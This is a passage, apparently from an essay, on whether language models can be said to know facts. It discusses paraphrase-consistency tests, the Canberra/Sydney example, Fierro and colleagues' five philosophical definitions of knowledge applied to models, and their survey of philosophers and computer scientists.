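3. Otherwise, further tests look for the most frequent answers. If one answer stands out, knowledge is *consistent*. If two are about equally frequent, it is *conflicting*.

Consistent or conflicting knowledge counts as correct if the right answer is among the model's most frequent answers, and as wrong otherwise. The models were more often consistent than conflicted, and when they were conflicted, one of the two most frequent answers was usually right. The word "knowledge" is used loosely here, since it includes "consistent wrong knowledge".

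The tests pool the answers to all 20 paraphrases, so a model that always answers "Canberra" to ten wordings and "Sydney" to the other ten gets the same classification as one that picks between the cities at random every time. The difference matters for divided belief because only the first model has information tied to particular questions. To separate the two, researchers would have to sample each wording repeatedly and compare the answers across wordings.

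### Verdicts under other definitions of knowledge

Safety is only one proposal about what knowledge requires. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five others to language models. They count a model as believing a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. Their definitions are:

- *True belief*, after Crispin Sartwell. The model believes a true statement p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies p is false.
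- *Justified true belief*. The model believes a true statement and can offer some rationale for it.
- *Basic knowledge*, after Williamson. Knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus something else, which for a model they take to mean that p is in its "knowledge bank".
- *Intellectual virtue*, after Linda Zagzebski. The model believes a true statement, and only because it aims at the truth.
- *Predictive knowledge*, after J. L. Austin. The model probably has true belief, in Sartwell's sense, about p and about the relevant statements that follow from it.

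Fierro and colleagues credit the second definition to Nozick, but it is the traditional view, which Edmund Gettier challenged in 1963. Nozick proposed his own conditions, sensitivity and adherence, as an alternative to it.

Their demand for consistency goes well beyond paraphrase. They asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses, and it correctly answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. By the first definition, the model therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals. It did know this by the justified definition, because it could give a sound explanation, and by the predictive definition, because mammals mostly don't lay eggs. Taken literally, the first definition is too strict for people as well. Elga and Rayo point out that readers who know the word "dreamt" may still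 fail to think of an English word ending in "mt", and nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe.

A failed paraphrase is a more serious inconsistency than the one about platypuses, because seeing it takes no intermediate reasoning. The table shows what such a failure implies about whether the model knows that Canberra is the capital.

| Definition | "Sydney" in reply to a paraphrase | "I don't know" in reply to a paraphrase |
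|---|---|---|
| True belief | Rules out knowledge | Rules it out, if the model lacks confidence |
| Justified true belief | Doesn't rule it out | Doesn't rule it out |
| Basic knowledge | Depends on what the knowledge bank is | Depends on what the knowledge bank is |
| Intellectual virtue | Evidence against knowledge | Weak evidence against it |
| Predictive knowledge | Rules it out if such failures are common | Rules it out if such failures are common |

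Under the first definition, abstaining can count against knowledge as much as a false answer does, though it doesn't count against safety. The model has to be confident both that Canberra is Australia's capital and that Canberra serves as Australia's capital, because the second follows from the first. Under the third, saying that the model knows something means almost nothing if the knowledge bank contains whatever the model outputs, because the model would then "know" that Sydney is the capital too. Fierro and colleagues advise against using that version.

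Definitions of knowledge based on justification or virtue apply less directly to fragile answers. A model might produce a sensible rationale for "Canberra" and an equally fluent one for "Sydney", which would make us doubt that the first rationale had much to do with its answer. On Zagzebski's view, accidental success isn't knowledge, and a wrong answer to a paraphrase suggests that the right one may have been accidental. Neither definition requires answers to be stable across wordings, so a defender could still argue that the model knows the answer despite failing on the paraphrase.

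These two definitions were the most popular when Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was accepted by 62 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists, and justified true belief by 47 and 57 percent. For true belief, 49 percent of the philosophers disagreed with the definition, while 52 percent of the computer scientists agreed with it. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 11 percent of the philosophers said yes and 54 percent said no, compared with 34 and 31 percent of the computer scientists.

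The survey included only about 38 computer scientists, so one person shifts their figures by almost three percentage points. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than those of late 2026, which may matter for the last question. The survey can't show whether respondents think knowledge requires consistency, because its statement of true belief left out the requirement that a belief fit with what follows from it. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in their statement of predictive knowledge misled some respondents, so the wording may explain the low support for that definition.
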